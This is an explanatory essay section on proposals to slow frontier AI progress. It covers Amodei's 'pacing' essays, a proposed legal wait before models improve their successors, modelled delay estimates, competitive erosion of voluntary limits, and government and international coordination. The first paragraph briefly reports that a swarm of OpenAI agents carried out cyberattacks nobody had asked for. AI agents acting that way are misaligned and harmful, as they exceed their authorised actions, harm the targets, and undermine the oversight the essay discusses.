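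In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive went further, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly, though without halting training (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian ones.

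*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a legal "speed limit". After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

Such waits may delay progress only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delays. Even if the 60-to-90-day rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout take-off, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The delays are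 so short presumably because a company can keep using its previous model while it waits. The model's inputs are very uncertain, but the estimates would have to be many times too low for the current pledge to make a fast take-off gradual.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the pledge to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then delay that level by 84 days, even if all other progress stopped during each wait.

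### How competition wears limits down

A company that waits gives an advantage to a rival that doesn't. If one company keeps every new model out of research for 90 days and its rival doesn't, then after four generations the rival has had 360 more days of research from its newest models. The pressure to shorten the wait grows as the models get better, because each day of their work is worth more.

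Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. But he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Both effects are probably real. Recruitment can quickly spread practices that are easy to adopt, but it does little to protect a practice that could make a company lose its lead.

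Governments could reduce the disadvantage of restraint by imposing it on everyone. In the United States, they have so far relied mostly on companies' promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement from September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

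OpenAI itself says this isn't enough. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules and on governments to agree when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

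Even a strict American law wouldn't cover foreign developers. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He thinks it would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a shared speed limit would require each country to check what the other's companies were doing with their own models.

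A set of voluntary promises can be fragile. Suppose six companies promise to keep people in charge of AI research, and each has a 5% chance of dropping the promise in any year. The chance that all six keep it is 74% for one year and only 21% for five. These figures assume that each company decides independently. In practice, one company's defection would make the others more likely to follow, while a law with real penalties could make them all keep the promise.

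If a forecaster expects progress to stay gradual because people will insist on staying involved, they are predicting how companies, courts and governments will behave. Better benchmarks can't test that prediction. The forecaster needs to say who will enforce the limit on automation, which competitors it will cover, and what will happen to a company that breaks it.
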